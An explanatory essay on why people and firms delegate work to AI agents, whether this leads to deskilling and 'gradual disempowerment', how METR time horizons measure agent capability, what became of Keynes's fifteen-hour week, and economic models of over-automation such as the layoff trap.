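# Handing Work to AI: Why People Delegate and Whether Society Becomes Dependent

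## From handing over a task to depending on the machine

Delegating to AI means giving a task to an AI system and only specifying or checking the result. People and firms delegate because the machine is cheaper or faster than they are, or because they would rather not do the work. Few of these decisions matter much individually, but some writers argue that together they could matter a great deal, because a society that handed most of its productive work to machines might lose the skills to take it back and the influence to insist on doing so, and might not mind losing them.

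Parts of this argument are old. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes forecast a fifteen-hour working week for his grandchildren's generation. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge later wrote of the "willing slave", a machine far more capable than people that serves them gladly. In the reverse case, willing subjection, people accept the rule of others in return for comfort. The most recent version is "gradual disempowerment", the idea that people could lose control through many ordinary decisions to replace them with machines, even if machines never seize power. CBS News covered the idea in October 2026 in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, which quotes a researcher calling it "a civilization-scale problem".

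### An accounting firm

Imagine a firm that keeps the books for about sixty shops and restaurants. It has two partners, three accountants and three juniors. The juniors do the bookkeeping. They enter invoices, assign each payment to a category and compare the ledger with the bank statement until the two agree. The work is dull, but everyone senior in the firm learned the trade by doing it.

The firm first buys a program that proposes a category for each payment, which a junior accepts or corrects. This is augmentation, the use of AI to help a person who still does the task. A year later the partners subscribe to an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out a task of many steps without a person directing each one. The agent closes a client's monthly accounts by itself, and a partner reviews the result. The firm has now delegated its bookkeeping. An economist would call the same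 event automation, because machines now do tasks that people used to do. Only the partners delegated, since they chose to hand the work to a machine and the juniors who used to do it did not.

The partners stop hiring juniors because they have no bookkeeping to give them. Deskilling follows, meaning that people lose an ability through lack of practice, or never acquire it, because a machine does the work. The accountants, who could once close a month's books in an afternoon, become slow and miss things, and the few newcomers have never done it.

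Then the supplier doubles its price. The contract lets the firm cancel at thirty days' notice, but nobody in the office can do sixty sets of books by hand. The firm now depends on the AI system, meaning that doing without it has become very difficult or impossible, regardless of the firm's formal right to stop using it. Dependence is not harmful in itself, and the firm already depended on its bank and the power grid without trouble. Whether it becomes harmful depends on whether the firm has an alternative, which depends largely on what other firms have done. The firm can hire bookkeepers trained elsewhere if other firms kept training juniors after it stopped, but there will be nobody to hire if they all stopped.

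Bargaining power is the influence people have because others need their work, taxes, spending or cooperation. The juniors used to have some, because clients would have missed their deadlines if all three juniors had resigned in the last week of the tax season, and the partners knew this at every pay review. With the agent in place, the juniors no longer have that power. The partners have also lost some of theirs, since the supplier can now charge what it likes.

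Human disempowerment is the loss, by people in general, of the ability to steer the economy, state and culture they live in, which is a far greater loss than one accounting firm becoming helpless. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define permanent disempowerment as humanity losing both meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilization and any realistic means of regaining it. They add that this could happen while people survive and even prosper.

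### Five claims

To get from the firm to a disempowered humanity, an argument needs five separate claims.

1. People and firms have an incentive to delegate work to AI.
2. They act on that incentive willingly.
3. Their skills, and their alternatives to the machine, then decay.
4. They lose bargaining power.
5. They end up subject to whoever or whatever provides for them, and may not object.

Each of these can be true while the next is false. An incentive to delegate does not guarantee a willing choice. The partners may keep their juniors because clients like to talk to a person, or because the partners themselves distrust the agent. They may also delegate reluctantly because a rival has cut its fees. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) stresses this kind of pressure, arguing that competition gives corporations reason to automate labour, which could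 lead to mass unemployment and dependence on AI. The distinction matters for regulation, because partners who delegate only to keep up with a rival might welcome a rule that bound every firm, while those glad to be rid of the bookkeeping would fight it.

Willing delegation, in turn, need not destroy skills. The firm could have its juniors do five clients' books by hand each month to stay in practice. Even if a skill disappears entirely, the people who had it need not lose bargaining power, because employers can still need them for other work. The former bookkeepers might advise restaurants on whether to open a second branch, and earn more than before.

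The step from losing bargaining power to subjection is the largest in the argument. A retired bookkeeper can no longer threaten to withhold her work, but she can still vote, owns her flat and can take the pension fund to court. For her to become subject to her providers, those protections would have to fail as well. The usual worry is that they ultimately depend on the bargaining power of people who still work. That is a further claim about how states behave, which evidence about bookkeeping can't establish.

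Sienicki and Sienicki argue that delegation alone does not amount to disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, a replacement for the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Each transition needs its own argument. Even a reader who gave each of the five claims a probability of 80%, assuming the earlier ones were true, should give the whole chain only about 33%.

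The same arithmetic can also understate the risk, because the chain's outcome can come about in other ways. Bookkeepers who keep all their skills still lose their bargaining power if the agent does the work for a tenth of their wage. A programme that preserved everyone's skills would then prevent the third claim from coming true, but the fourth would still be true. Sienicki and Sienicki also acknowledge that blocking one transition lowers the risk from that pathway, but that the effect on the total risk is unclear until someone has examined the alternatives.

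### What could count as evidence

No single method covers all five claims. Researchers study the incentive to delegate mainly by measuring what AI can do and at what price, and by building economic models. In a model, an economist starts from assumptions, usually written as equations, and derives what firms would do. This can prove that a conclusion follows from the assumptions, for example that competing firms would each replace more staff than is best for them as a group, but not that real firms resemble the ones in the model. Records of working hours add a historical check, because earlier machines also saved labour and the records show how much of that saving people took as leisure. But those machines left people plenty of other work to do, and future ones may not.

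Experiments can help show whether people delegate willingly. A researcher who randomly assigns which participants may use an AI system, or what it costs them, can find out what causes them to hand over a task. But a volunteer who gives a chatbot a puzzle for twenty minutes risks nothing, while the partners risk their licence. Observing real use captures real stakes, although researchers have to guess at motives and early users may differ from everyone else. Researchers can ask about motives directly in surveys, but respondents lose nothing by answering inaccurately, and many have never used the systems in question. A bookkeeper who tells a pollster that she wants to keep her work might answer differently after seeing a competitor's lower prices.

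Experiments work best for measuring the decay of skills. A researcher can train two groups the same way, let one of them work with AI, then take the AI away and test both. This can establish a loss over weeks or months. To study whether a profession loses its skills over a generation, researchers have to rely on observation, and many things change at once over that time. A firm whose junior staff get worse, for example, may also have started hiring weaker candidates. Lost alternatives are even harder to measure, because people find out what going back would take only when somebody tries.

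Researchers cannot run an experiment on the bargaining power of a whole population, so they have to rely on theory and comparison. The closest comparison is with rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing their people's work. These states give some idea of how a government treats people whose work it does not need. But they differ from other states in many ways besides oil, and their rulers still need some people to police the streets and staff the ministries. If machines could do those jobs, rulers might not need those people either.

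The closest evidence on the last claim comes from people who already live without having to work. Studying them can show whether such a life makes people passive or content, but not what it would be like for everyone to live that way at once, because these people live among others who do work, and most have a legal right to what supports them. Contentment is also hard to interpret, since people who raise no objection may be well off or may have lost the habit of objecting, and both groups could give the same answers on a questionnaire.

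### How much work AI can take over in late 2026

Whether the partners have anything to gain depends on how much of the work an agent can do. The usual measure is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced in March 2025. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, most of them in software, and records how long they take. It then gives AI agents the same tasks and fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the human time. The agent's time horizon is the human time at which that chance falls to one half, so an agent with a time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The time horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents work at several times human speed on the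 tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, an agent built on GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

By this measure AI can now take over a great deal. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about one hour in March 2025 and doubles about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them. They are also improving at work that is hard to score, but are less capable there. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows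 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful, and that the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Results are also uneven in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which measures what agents do for the firm's own researchers. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the agents finish 46% of research tasks of two to four hours unaided, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

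People disagree about how well the horizons carry over to ordinary work. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports a far larger gap. At a success rate of 80%, an extrapolation from benchmark scores gives a horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026, which is 133 times the central estimate of about twelve minutes from OpenAI's internal work. Part of the gap may come from real tasks that nobody could have completed, an objection Naam addresses. Part of it comes from the stricter standard, since agents that finish nearly half of all two-to-four-hour tasks can still fall short of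 80% on much smaller ones. Whatever the causes, the partners should not read "27 hours" as three days of dependable bookkeeping.

METR gives reasons why even an eight-hour horizon would not let AI do every job. Its tasks suit a newcomer with no background knowledge, they come mainly from software, and they are cleaner than most paid work, which involves other people and has no automatic score. Some bookkeeping is similar to these tasks, since a program can check whether the ledger agrees with the bank statement. Other bookkeeping requires background knowledge, such as the fact that a certain restaurant pays the owner's cousin in cash every August, which a junior learns over the telephone. An agent that has to click through a bank's website faces a further obstacle. In January, METR (2026) estimated that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.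 However, METR has found similar exponential trends in different kinds of work. If the gap has stayed the same and the present doubling time applies, visual computer use is roughly nineteen to twenty-four months behind software.

An agent that fails half the time can still be worth having. Let *h* be the cost of doing a month's books by hand, *a* the price of the agent, *c* the cost of checking its work and *p* its chance of success. If the check catches every failure and the firm redoes those months by hand, delegation costs *a* + *c* + (1 − *p*)*h* on average, which is less than *h* whenever *a* + *c* < *ph*. If *p* is one half and the books take a junior eight hours, delegation saves money when the agent and the check together cost less than four hours of the junior's wages. The saving depends on the check, and the partner can check the work because she spent her first years in the firm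 keeping books.

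## Keynes's fifteen-hour week and what happened to working hours

If an agent saves the accounting partners a few hours on each client's books, they can go home earlier or take on more clients. Keynes expected people in their position to go home earlier. He first gave *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) as a talk in 1928, expanded it into a lecture in Madrid in June 1930, and published it that October, during a slump. His forecast can now be checked against almost a century of records.

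### What Keynes predicted

Keynes observed that the average standard of life had hardly changed between 2000 BC and about 1700, which he put down to a lack of important inventions and a failure to accumulate capital. Since then, inventions and capital had both multiplied. If capital grew at a compound rate of 2% a year, he reckoned, the world would have seven and a half times as much of it in a century. He also thought technical efficiency was improving by more than 1% a year. He predicted that by 2030 people in "progressive countries" would live between four and eight times as well as in 1930, assuming no important wars and no important increase in population. That range requires annual growth of only 1.4% to 2.1%.

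Keynes argued that higher incomes would lead to shorter hours by distinguishing absolute needs from relative ones. We feel absolute needs whatever other people have, and relative needs only because satisfying them lifts us above others. He granted that relative needs may be insatiable, since they rise with everyone's standard of living. But he expected people to satisfy their absolute needs before long, and then prefer to put their energy into something other than earning money.

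Keynes expected the transition to a fifteen-hour week to bring "technological unemployment", his term for jobs lost because people find ways of saving labour faster than they find new uses for it. He considered this a "temporary phase of maladjustment".

Keynes mentioned the fifteen-hour week only briefly, and more as a way of rationing work than as an estimate of how much people would need to do. He thought people would want some work for ages to come, out of habit, and would therefore share what remained as widely as possible, with three hours a day being enough to satisfy most of them.

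Keynes was less cheerful about how people would spend their free time. He wrote that no country could look forward to the age of leisure "without a dread", and asked whether to expect a general nervous breakdown. The rich of his time already had the leisure he expected everyone to have, and he thought that most of those without duties or ties had failed badly at living without work. He believed that people would do better with experience, which studies of people without jobs can test. He did not explain how people would still receive an income when there was so little paid work.

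### Income and hours since 1930

Keynes was right about income. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that output per person in 2008 was about 4.4 times its 1930 level in Britain and roughly five times in the United States, France and Germany. That is growth of about 1.9% to 2.1% a year, near the top of Keynes's range, and his forecast still had more than twenty years to run. Incomes grew this much even though both of his assumptions failed. A world war began within a decade, and the world's population has roughly quadrupled.

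He was also right that hours would fall, but wrong about how far. DataHub's *Working Hours* reproduces the longest series, by the economic historians Michael Huberman and Chris Minns, for twelve rich countries. A typical worker in these countries worked 3,000 to 3,800 hours a year in 1870 and about 1,400 to 1,800 by 2000. In Germany, according to Our World in Data, a site that publishes long-run statistics, annual hours fell from 3,284 in 1870 to 1,354 in 2017. In Britain they fell by around 40%. In France they fell from 3,168 in 1870 to 1,443 in 2000. Sources can differ by up to 200 hours for the same country, according to Our World in Data, but that is small compared with France's fall of 1,725 hours.

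A fifteen-hour week without holidays comes to 780 hours a year. The table compares that with the French and German figures and with 2017 figures for the United States and Singapore from HumanProgress, another data site.

| Country | Annual hours per worker | Hours a week, spread over 52 weeks | Multiple of Keynes's 780 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany (2017) | 1,354 | 26 | 1.7 |
| France (2000) | 1,443 | 28 | 1.9 |
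| United States (2017) | 1,763 | 34 | 2.3 |
| Singapore (2017) | 2,237 | 43 | 2.9 |

These averages include part-time workers and count holidays as weeks of no work, so a full-time German employee works well over 26 hours in an ordinary week. But the averages also leave out the years people now spend in education and retirement, and some of the leisure Keynes expected has come in that form.

*Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future* (Boppart and Krusell, 2020) finds that hours fall by a little under 0.5% a year across countries and over the long run, though they show no trend in the postwar United States. For Keynes's prediction to come true, hours would have had to fall more than twice as fast, by 1.1% a year, to go from 45 a week in 1930 to fifteen in 2030. At the historical rate, a 45-hour week in 1930 would shrink to about 28 hours by 2030 and would not reach fifteen until after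 2150.

### Why a higher wage can shorten the week or lengthen it

Higher wages have two opposing effects on how much people want to work. People can afford more of everything, including free time, so they want to work less. Economists call this the income effect. But an hour off now costs them more in lost pay, which gives them a reason to work more. This is the substitution effect. Hours fall only if the income effect is stronger.

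A small model makes this exact. Suppose a person gains utility from consumption *c* and loses it by working *h* hours:

*u* = *c*^(1−σ)/(1−σ) − *h*^(1+φ)/(1+φ)

The parameter σ measures how quickly further consumption loses its value as a person gets richer, and φ measures how quickly further hours become more of a burden. The person lives on a wage *w*, so *c* = *wh*. One more hour of work brings in *w*, which is worth *w* · *c*^(−σ) to her, and costs her *h*^φ in effort. She works until the two are equal. Substituting *wh* for *c* gives *w*^(1−σ) = *h*^(φ+σ), and therefore

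*h* = *w*^((1−σ)/(φ+σ))

The exponent is the elasticity of hours with respect to the wage, roughly the percentage change in hours when the wage rises by 1%. If σ is 1, the exponent is zero, so the two effects cancel and hours stay the same as wages rise. If σ is above 1, hours fall as wages rise.

If wages rise fivefold, about as much as output per person did, and hours fall from 45 to 15, the elasticity has to be ln(1/3)/ln(5), or about −0.68. With φ = 1, that requires a σ of about 5.3. People with a σ this high lose interest in consumption very quickly. With five times the wage and a third of the hours, they consume only 1.7 times as much as before.

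Keynes predicted a standard of life four to eight times as high. If he meant consumption, people could not have reached it by working fifteen hours a week at five times the wage. With the same share of the population in work, output per hour would have had to become 12 to 24 times as high, growing by 2.5% to 3.2% a year. A fifteen-hour week would then require less extreme tastes, with σ between about 2.1 and 2.6, but this growth is much faster than the rates Keynes discussed. The growth that took place was roughly enough for either the income or the leisure he predicted, but not for both in full.

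If wages grew by about 2% a year while hours fell at the rate Boppart and Krusell report, the measured elasticity is roughly −0.23, far from −0.68, and σ is about 1.6 with φ = 1. At that elasticity, a fivefold rise in wages shortens a 45-hour week to about 31 hours. The estimate comes from the behaviour of whole countries, so it reflects laws, unions and taxes as well as individual taste. For the postwar United States, the same calculation gives an elasticity of about zero.

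In an essay in Pecchi and Piga's collection *Revisiting Keynes*, Gary Becker and Luis Rayo suggest a reason for Keynes's mistake. The leisured people he knew lived on inherited capital, which let them afford more leisure without raising the pay they would lose by taking time off. Most people since 1930 have become richer through higher wages, which do raise the pay they lose when they take time off.

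The same distinction matters for AI. In the model, *w* is what the worker earns in an hour, not necessarily what she produces. If an AI agent lets a bookkeeper close twice as many accounts in a day and her firm keeps the whole gain, her wage doesn't change, and she has no reason in the model to work less. Whether automation raises wages at all is a separate question, and economic models differ on it.

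### Explanations for the shortfall

The model describes the shortfall as a low σ but does not explain it. One possible explanation is that wants grew. Nobody in 1930 was working to afford a dishwasher and a yearly flight to the Mediterranean. Robert Skidelsky, Keynes's biographer, and his son Edward argue in *How Much Is Enough?* that capitalism keeps inflaming such wants, so people never reach the point of satisfaction that Keynes expected. New goods probably explain part of why hours stayed long. They explain less of the difference between countries, because Germans and Americans can buy much the same things, yet Americans worked about 400 hours more in 2017.

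Status competition is a variation on this, and Keynes partly conceded it when he called relative needs insatiable. The economist Robert Frank, another contributor to *Revisiting Keynes*, has long argued that people judge what they have against what those around them have. To include this in the model, suppose that people care about their own consumption divided by the θ-th power of average consumption, where θ is zero if they ignore other people and one if only their relative position matters. When everybody's wage rises together, the population behaves as if its σ were σ − θ(σ − 1). If θ is one, this equals one for any original σ, and hours do not fall. If θ were about 0.86, even people with the σ of 5.3 that Keynes's forecast needs would cut their hours only as much as people actually have.

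Records of hours therefore do not show whether people want a great deal or want little but refuse to fall behind others. The second group would welcome a law that shortened everyone's week, because they could work less without falling behind.

In Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost*, Robert Skidelsky stresses inequality as the reason working hours stopped falling in the 1980s. He argues that the well-off have seized most of the productivity gains made since then. Workers whose pay has not risen have no extra income to lead them to work less. The timing fits some countries better than others. American hours had no downward trend for decades before the 1980s, even in years when ordinary wages grew quickly. However, Huberman and Minns, whose abstract Our World in Data reproduces, found that Americans already worked longer than Europeans at a given income from about 1900, and that inequality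 and the strength of labour affected hours before 1913 about as much as they did after 1970. Inequality therefore explains differences between countries better than it explains why hours stopped falling in a particular decade.

Some people also work long hours because they like their jobs, as Richard Freeman points out in *Revisiting Keynes*. He adds that large gaps in pay reward those who put in extra hours to win promotion. Keynes accepted that people enjoy working, but thought three hours a day would be enough for them. The best evidence that enjoyment is not the main reason for long hours comes from workers who have saved time by using AI. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers and found that those who saved more time reported a larger rise in job satisfaction, even when their output had not changed. These savings are small, though,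 and someone who is happy to lose an hour of paperwork might not be happy to lose two days of work a week.

The economist David Spencer puts more weight on power in the workplace. Most employees can seldom choose their hours, because their options are a full-time job, a worse-paid part-time one, or no job. On this view, people may want Keynes's fifteen-hour week but have no way to ask for it. The American and German figures and Huberman and Minns's findings on the strength of labour are consistent with this view, but also with several others. A more direct test is to look at what happens to time that a machine has just saved, and who decides how to use it.

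### What people do with the time AI saves

Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan and Bill Gates have revived Keynes's forecast, saying that AI could bring a two- or three-day working week. Schawbel (2026) rejects this prospect in *AI will not give you Fridays off*.

So far, most users report saving no more than a few hours a week. The Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026) reports a median saving of three hours among users in an eleven-country survey by the European Central Bank. The US Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) gives lower figures, with 31% of recent users saving one to two hours and a quarter saving less than one. In *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) report that the 9% of American workers who save eight hours or more a week account for over half of all the hours saved. Even so, three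 hours taken entirely as time off from a forty-hour week would equal about sixteen years of the long-run decline in working hours.

Payroll records show no such change. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in eleven occupations, including accounting, that AI chatbots should affect early. They linked the answers to monthly records of pay and hours, then compared workers who had taken up chatbots with similar workers who had not, before and after ChatGPT appeared. The difference in hours was close to zero, and they could rule out an average effect of more than 2% in either direction. This held even for daily users. Most users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks in the same job. Fewer than 10% took time off, according to Futurism's account of the research.

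If accountants behave like this, one who no longer reconciles ledgers will spend the time advising clients. She gets out of practice at bookkeeping without gaining any leisure, so deskilling can happen without Keynes's shorter week. However, the Danish records end in December 2024, a few months before METR measured time horizons of about an hour. They cover people working with an assistant and provide little evidence about firms that hand whole jobs to an agent.

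Suh and Oh reach a different conclusion for Korea, that workers mainly took the gain as leisure on the job, finishing the same work with less effort and staying at their desks. Users spent 3.8% less time working, and the time they saved had almost no correlation (0.008) with changes in their output. But respondents estimated both their time and their output, and errors in those estimates would push the correlation towards zero even if a real connection existed. Part of the saved time also seems to have gone to something other than leisure. In a forty-hour week, a 3.8% saving is about an hour and a half, while the share of the working day that users spent on leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points, or about half an hour a week.

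The Danish and Korean findings conflict less than they appear to. Payroll records show how many hours employees work but not how hard they work during them, so Danish workers could be taking longer breaks without affecting the figures. Neither country's data show many people leaving work earlier.

Some American evidence suggests that AI makes the working day longer. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) used 24-hour time diaries from a national sample of Americans. It compared 2022 with 2023, before and after most people had heard of ChatGPT, across occupations that differed in how many of their tasks generative AI could help with. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of this exposure was associated with 3.75 more hours of work a week and 3.85 fewer hours of leisure. The paper also measured exposure to AI in general from 2004 to 2023, using the overlap between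 patents and job descriptions. The same move on this measure was associated with 2.25 more hours of work a week, or about 1.15 when each occupation was compared only with itself over time.

The 3.75-hour figure is hard to accept as an effect of ChatGPT. It is more than a tenth of the sample's average working week, it appeared within about a year, and many people in exposed occupations were not yet using the tool. Jiang and colleagues knew each diarist's occupation but not whether she used AI, so anything else that lengthened office hours in 2023 could have contributed. Humlum and Vestergaard, who had data on individual use, found no effect. A smaller effect might still be real, because diaries capture unpaid evening work that payroll records can miss.

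Their results on employers' power may be more useful than the headline number. Hours rose more where a few employers dominated local hiring for an occupation, and where competition forced firms to pass their gains on to customers. Among jobs that people could do from home, hours also rose more in those more exposed to AI monitoring when offices closed in 2020. These results fit Spencer's explanation. Lazer and colleagues found something similar when they surveyed workers. Where almost everyone at a workplace uses AI, 66% say that their employer has expected more work since it became available, compared with 25% where only a few people use it. But demanding employers may also be the ones who push AI hardest, so AI may not be what raised their expectations.

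Records from inside firms are more precise but cover narrower groups. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), a field experiment with 6,441 office workers, access to Microsoft's Copilot assistant reduced the time they spent on email outside working hours by 0.3 hours a week, from an average of 2.2. Time in meetings did not change. These workers kept a little of the time they saved, perhaps because an employer cannot easily fill somebody's evening with new tasks. By contrast, software developers at the company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) were active on about one more day a month after they adopted AI, and the share of their activity that fell outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. Both measures exaggerate any change in hours, because a developer who submits more code leaves more timestamps. Most of the additional output came from busier days. In *Employees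 Who Use AI End Up Working Vastly More Time Per Day*, Wilkins (2026) reports a monitoring-software firm's finding that heavy AI users work up to 90 minutes longer a day. This evidence is weaker because it compares users with non-users, and people with long days have more reason to use AI.

People seem to keep the time that AI saves them at home, where no employer decides how they use it. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, followed the web browsing of more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. Households that adopt ChatGPT may differ from others, so the researchers used browsing from 2021, before its release, to predict who would find it useful, and relied only on the part of adoption that this predicted. Adopting ChatGPT raised leisure browsing to about four and a half times what it would otherwise have been (an increase of about 150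 log points). Time on productive tasks such as job searches and research stayed the same, although the households used ChatGPT mostly for those tasks. Blank and colleagues infer that people got more done in the same time and used the time they saved for entertainment.

An increase that large is somewhat doubtful. The estimate depends on the assumption that a household's browsing habits in 2021 affected its later leisure only through ChatGPT, but the pandemic was already changing those habits. The data also exclude phones and offline activities, so some of the added leisure on computers may have replaced leisure elsewhere. If leisure did increase, the contrast with Denmark supports the view that it matters a good deal who controls the time. It does not show that employees would choose a fifteen-hour week if they could, because saving an hour on a job search at home doesn't reduce anyone's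 pay.

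## Economic models of why firms automate, and automate too much

Economists now often study how automation affects wages using the task model, which Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed in 2018. The model also helps explain why firms delegate work, and economists have since used versions of it to ask whether firms delegate too much.

### The task model

The task model treats production as a list of tasks, and firms assign each one to a person or a machine, whichever costs less per unit of output. In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026), a machine that costs *r* and completes *m* units of a task replaces a worker who costs *w* and completes *n* units if *r*/*m* < *w*/*n*. Suppose a junior bookkeeper earns $25 an hour and reconciles five bank statements in that time, at $5 each. An AI agent that costs $3 an hour and reconciles only two is slower, but it costs $1.50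 per statement, so the firm uses the agent. By the same rule, firms leave some tasks to people even though a machine could do them, because the people cost less per unit.

Suppose that machines do a share *J* of all tasks. In Fornaro and Wolf's version workers then receive a share 1 − *J* of total output *Y*, so if there are *L* workers the wage is

*w* = (1 − *J*) · *Y*/*L*

Automation changes both parts of this product. It lowers 1 − *J* through the displacement effect, as machines take over tasks that people used to be paid for. It also raises *Y*/*L* through the productivity effect, as production gets cheaper and the economy can afford more of everything, including the tasks that people still do. If machines go from 30% of tasks to 40%, the workers' share falls from 70% to 60%, and output per worker has to rise by about 17% to keep the wage the same. A machine that is only slightly cheaper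 than the worker it replaces will not raise output that much. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so" automation.

Wages can also recover because people find new tasks that machines cannot yet do, which raises 1 − *J* again. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas write in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) that it has historically kept displacement in check, but they cite research that displacement has intensified over the past four decades and that new work has not always kept pace. Displacement also limits itself to some extent, since laid-off workers compete for the remaining jobs and push wages down, which gives firms less reason to automate further.

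None of this implies that firms automate too much. When a firm picks the cheaper method for each task, its choice is a mistake for society only if some of the cost falls on others. Economists call such a cost an externality.

### The layoff trap

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that firms may automate too much because workers are also customers. A firm that lays off a bookkeeper saves her wage, but when she then spends less, most of the lost sales fall on other firms.

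Their model has *N* identical firms that sell the same product. Each has the same number of positions and chooses what share α of them to automate. A worker costs *w* and a machine costs *c*, so each automated position saves

*s* = *w* − *c*

The firm automates the easiest positions first, and fitting the machines in gets harder as it goes on. This adds a cost of (*k*/2)α² per position. A laid-off worker recovers a fraction η of her lost wage through a new job or benefits, and workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the product. Each layoff therefore removes spending of

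ℓ = λ(1 − η)*w*

The firms split the industry's revenue equally, so the firm that made the layoff loses only ℓ/*N* of this, and its rivals lose the rest. If the firm automates slightly more, its profit per position changes at the rate

*s* − ℓ/*N* − *k*α

Each firm stops automating when *s* − ℓ/*N* − *k*α reaches zero, at α = (*s* − ℓ/*N*)/*k*. If all the firms' owners could agree on one share, they would count all of the lost spending and stop when *s* − ℓ − *k*α reached zero, at α = (*s* − ℓ)/*k*. The difference is ℓ(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*. Firms acting separately therefore automate more than is good for their own owners, even if the workers' losses are ignored.

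In an example with ten firms, the wage is 1, a machine costs 0.3, λ = 0.5, η = 0.3 and *k* = 1. Each automated position saves *s* = 0.7 and removes ℓ = 0.35 of spending, of which the automating firm loses only 0.035. Every firm therefore automates 66.5% of its positions, although 35% would be best for the owners as a group. If all firms automate a share α, the owners gain (*s* − ℓ)α − (*k*/2)α² per position, which is about 0.061 at 35% but only 0.012 at 66.5%. The owners thus lose about four fifths of the gain they could have had from AI. The table shows how the result depends on the number of firms.

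| Number of firms | Share of positions automated | Owners' gain per position | Workers' income per position (1 before AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 0.061 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 52.5% | 0.046 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 66.5% | 0.012 | 0.53 |
| Very many | 70% | 0 | 0.51 |

A monopolist makes the efficient choice because it bears the full loss of any spending it destroys. More competition makes excessive automation worse, although economists usually expect competition to serve the public better than monopoly.

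Foreseeing the problem does not help firms avoid it. Rivals' choices affect a firm's profit but not its best choice, because their layoffs do not appear in *s* − ℓ/*N* − *k*α. Suppose nine of the ten firms automate only 35%. The tenth gains 0.061 if it does the same and 0.111 if it automates 66.5%. If the other nine automate 66.5%, the tenth ends up 0.038 worse off than before AI if it automates 35%, and 0.012 better off if it matches them. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm does better by automating more whatever the others do, though all would be better off if they all held back.

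In the model, better AI widens the gap. If a machine produces more than the worker it replaces, each firm automates even more, hoping to take customers from its rivals. But the firms all expand together, so none of them gains market share.

### Why a basic income leaves the incentive unchanged

A policy can slow automation in this model only if it changes something in *s* − ℓ/*N* − *k*α. A universal basic income does not, because it gives everyone the same sum and so raises every firm's revenue by an amount that does not depend on how many people the firm lays off. A tax on profits does not slow automation either. If the government takes 30% of profits, the choice that maximises a firm's profit before tax also maximises the 70% its owners keep.

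Both policies can still make workers much better off, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas do not reject them. Their result applies only to payments that go to everyone. Wage insurance for people who lose their jobs and effective retraining both raise η. In the example, raising η from 0.3 to 0.6 would narrow the gap between the actual and the best share from 31.5 to 18 percentage points. If η rose above 1, because laid-off workers found better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little.

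Giving workers a share of profits reduces automation less than one might expect. Even if workers received all the profits, the ten firms in the model would still automate 63.6% of positions. If five of the ten voluntarily agreed to automate less, those five would automate 52.5% of positions, but each could earn more by leaving the agreement.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour a tax τ on each automated position, which reduces the saving from *s* to *s* − τ. If τ equals the loss that a firm imposes on its rivals, ℓ(1 − 1/*N*), the firm chooses the share that is best for the group. In the example this tax is 0.315, almost a third of a wage. The tax is meant only to correct firms' incentives, unlike proposals to tax AI computation to keep governments accountable to their people.

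Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that over-automation harms owners and workers alike, but whether owners would welcome the tax depends on who gets the revenue. At 35% automation, the tax costs owners 0.11 per position, more than the 0.061 they gain from AI. If the government returned all the revenue to firms in equal sums, owners would keep the full 0.061. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would rather spend it on the displaced workers. If workers in general instead received it as a lump sum and spent half of it on the product, owners would end up with about 0.006, slightly less than the 0.012 they get with no tax. Owners would then have a reason to lobby against the tax, even though over-automation harms them too.

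A government would also have to measure automation at each firm. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think it could do so roughly from payroll and procurement records, but they warn that a country acting alone could push automation abroad.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax several of their assumptions. The basic model holds wages fixed, but layoffs would tend to lower wages, making machines less attractive. If the wage in the example fell to 0.6, the gap would narrow from 31.5 points to 18.9 but not close, because each firm would still bear only a tenth of the loss in spending it causes. Lower wages are also a poor remedy because they make the remaining workers poorer. Letting new firms enter doesn't remove the gap either, and can widen it by splitting the market further.

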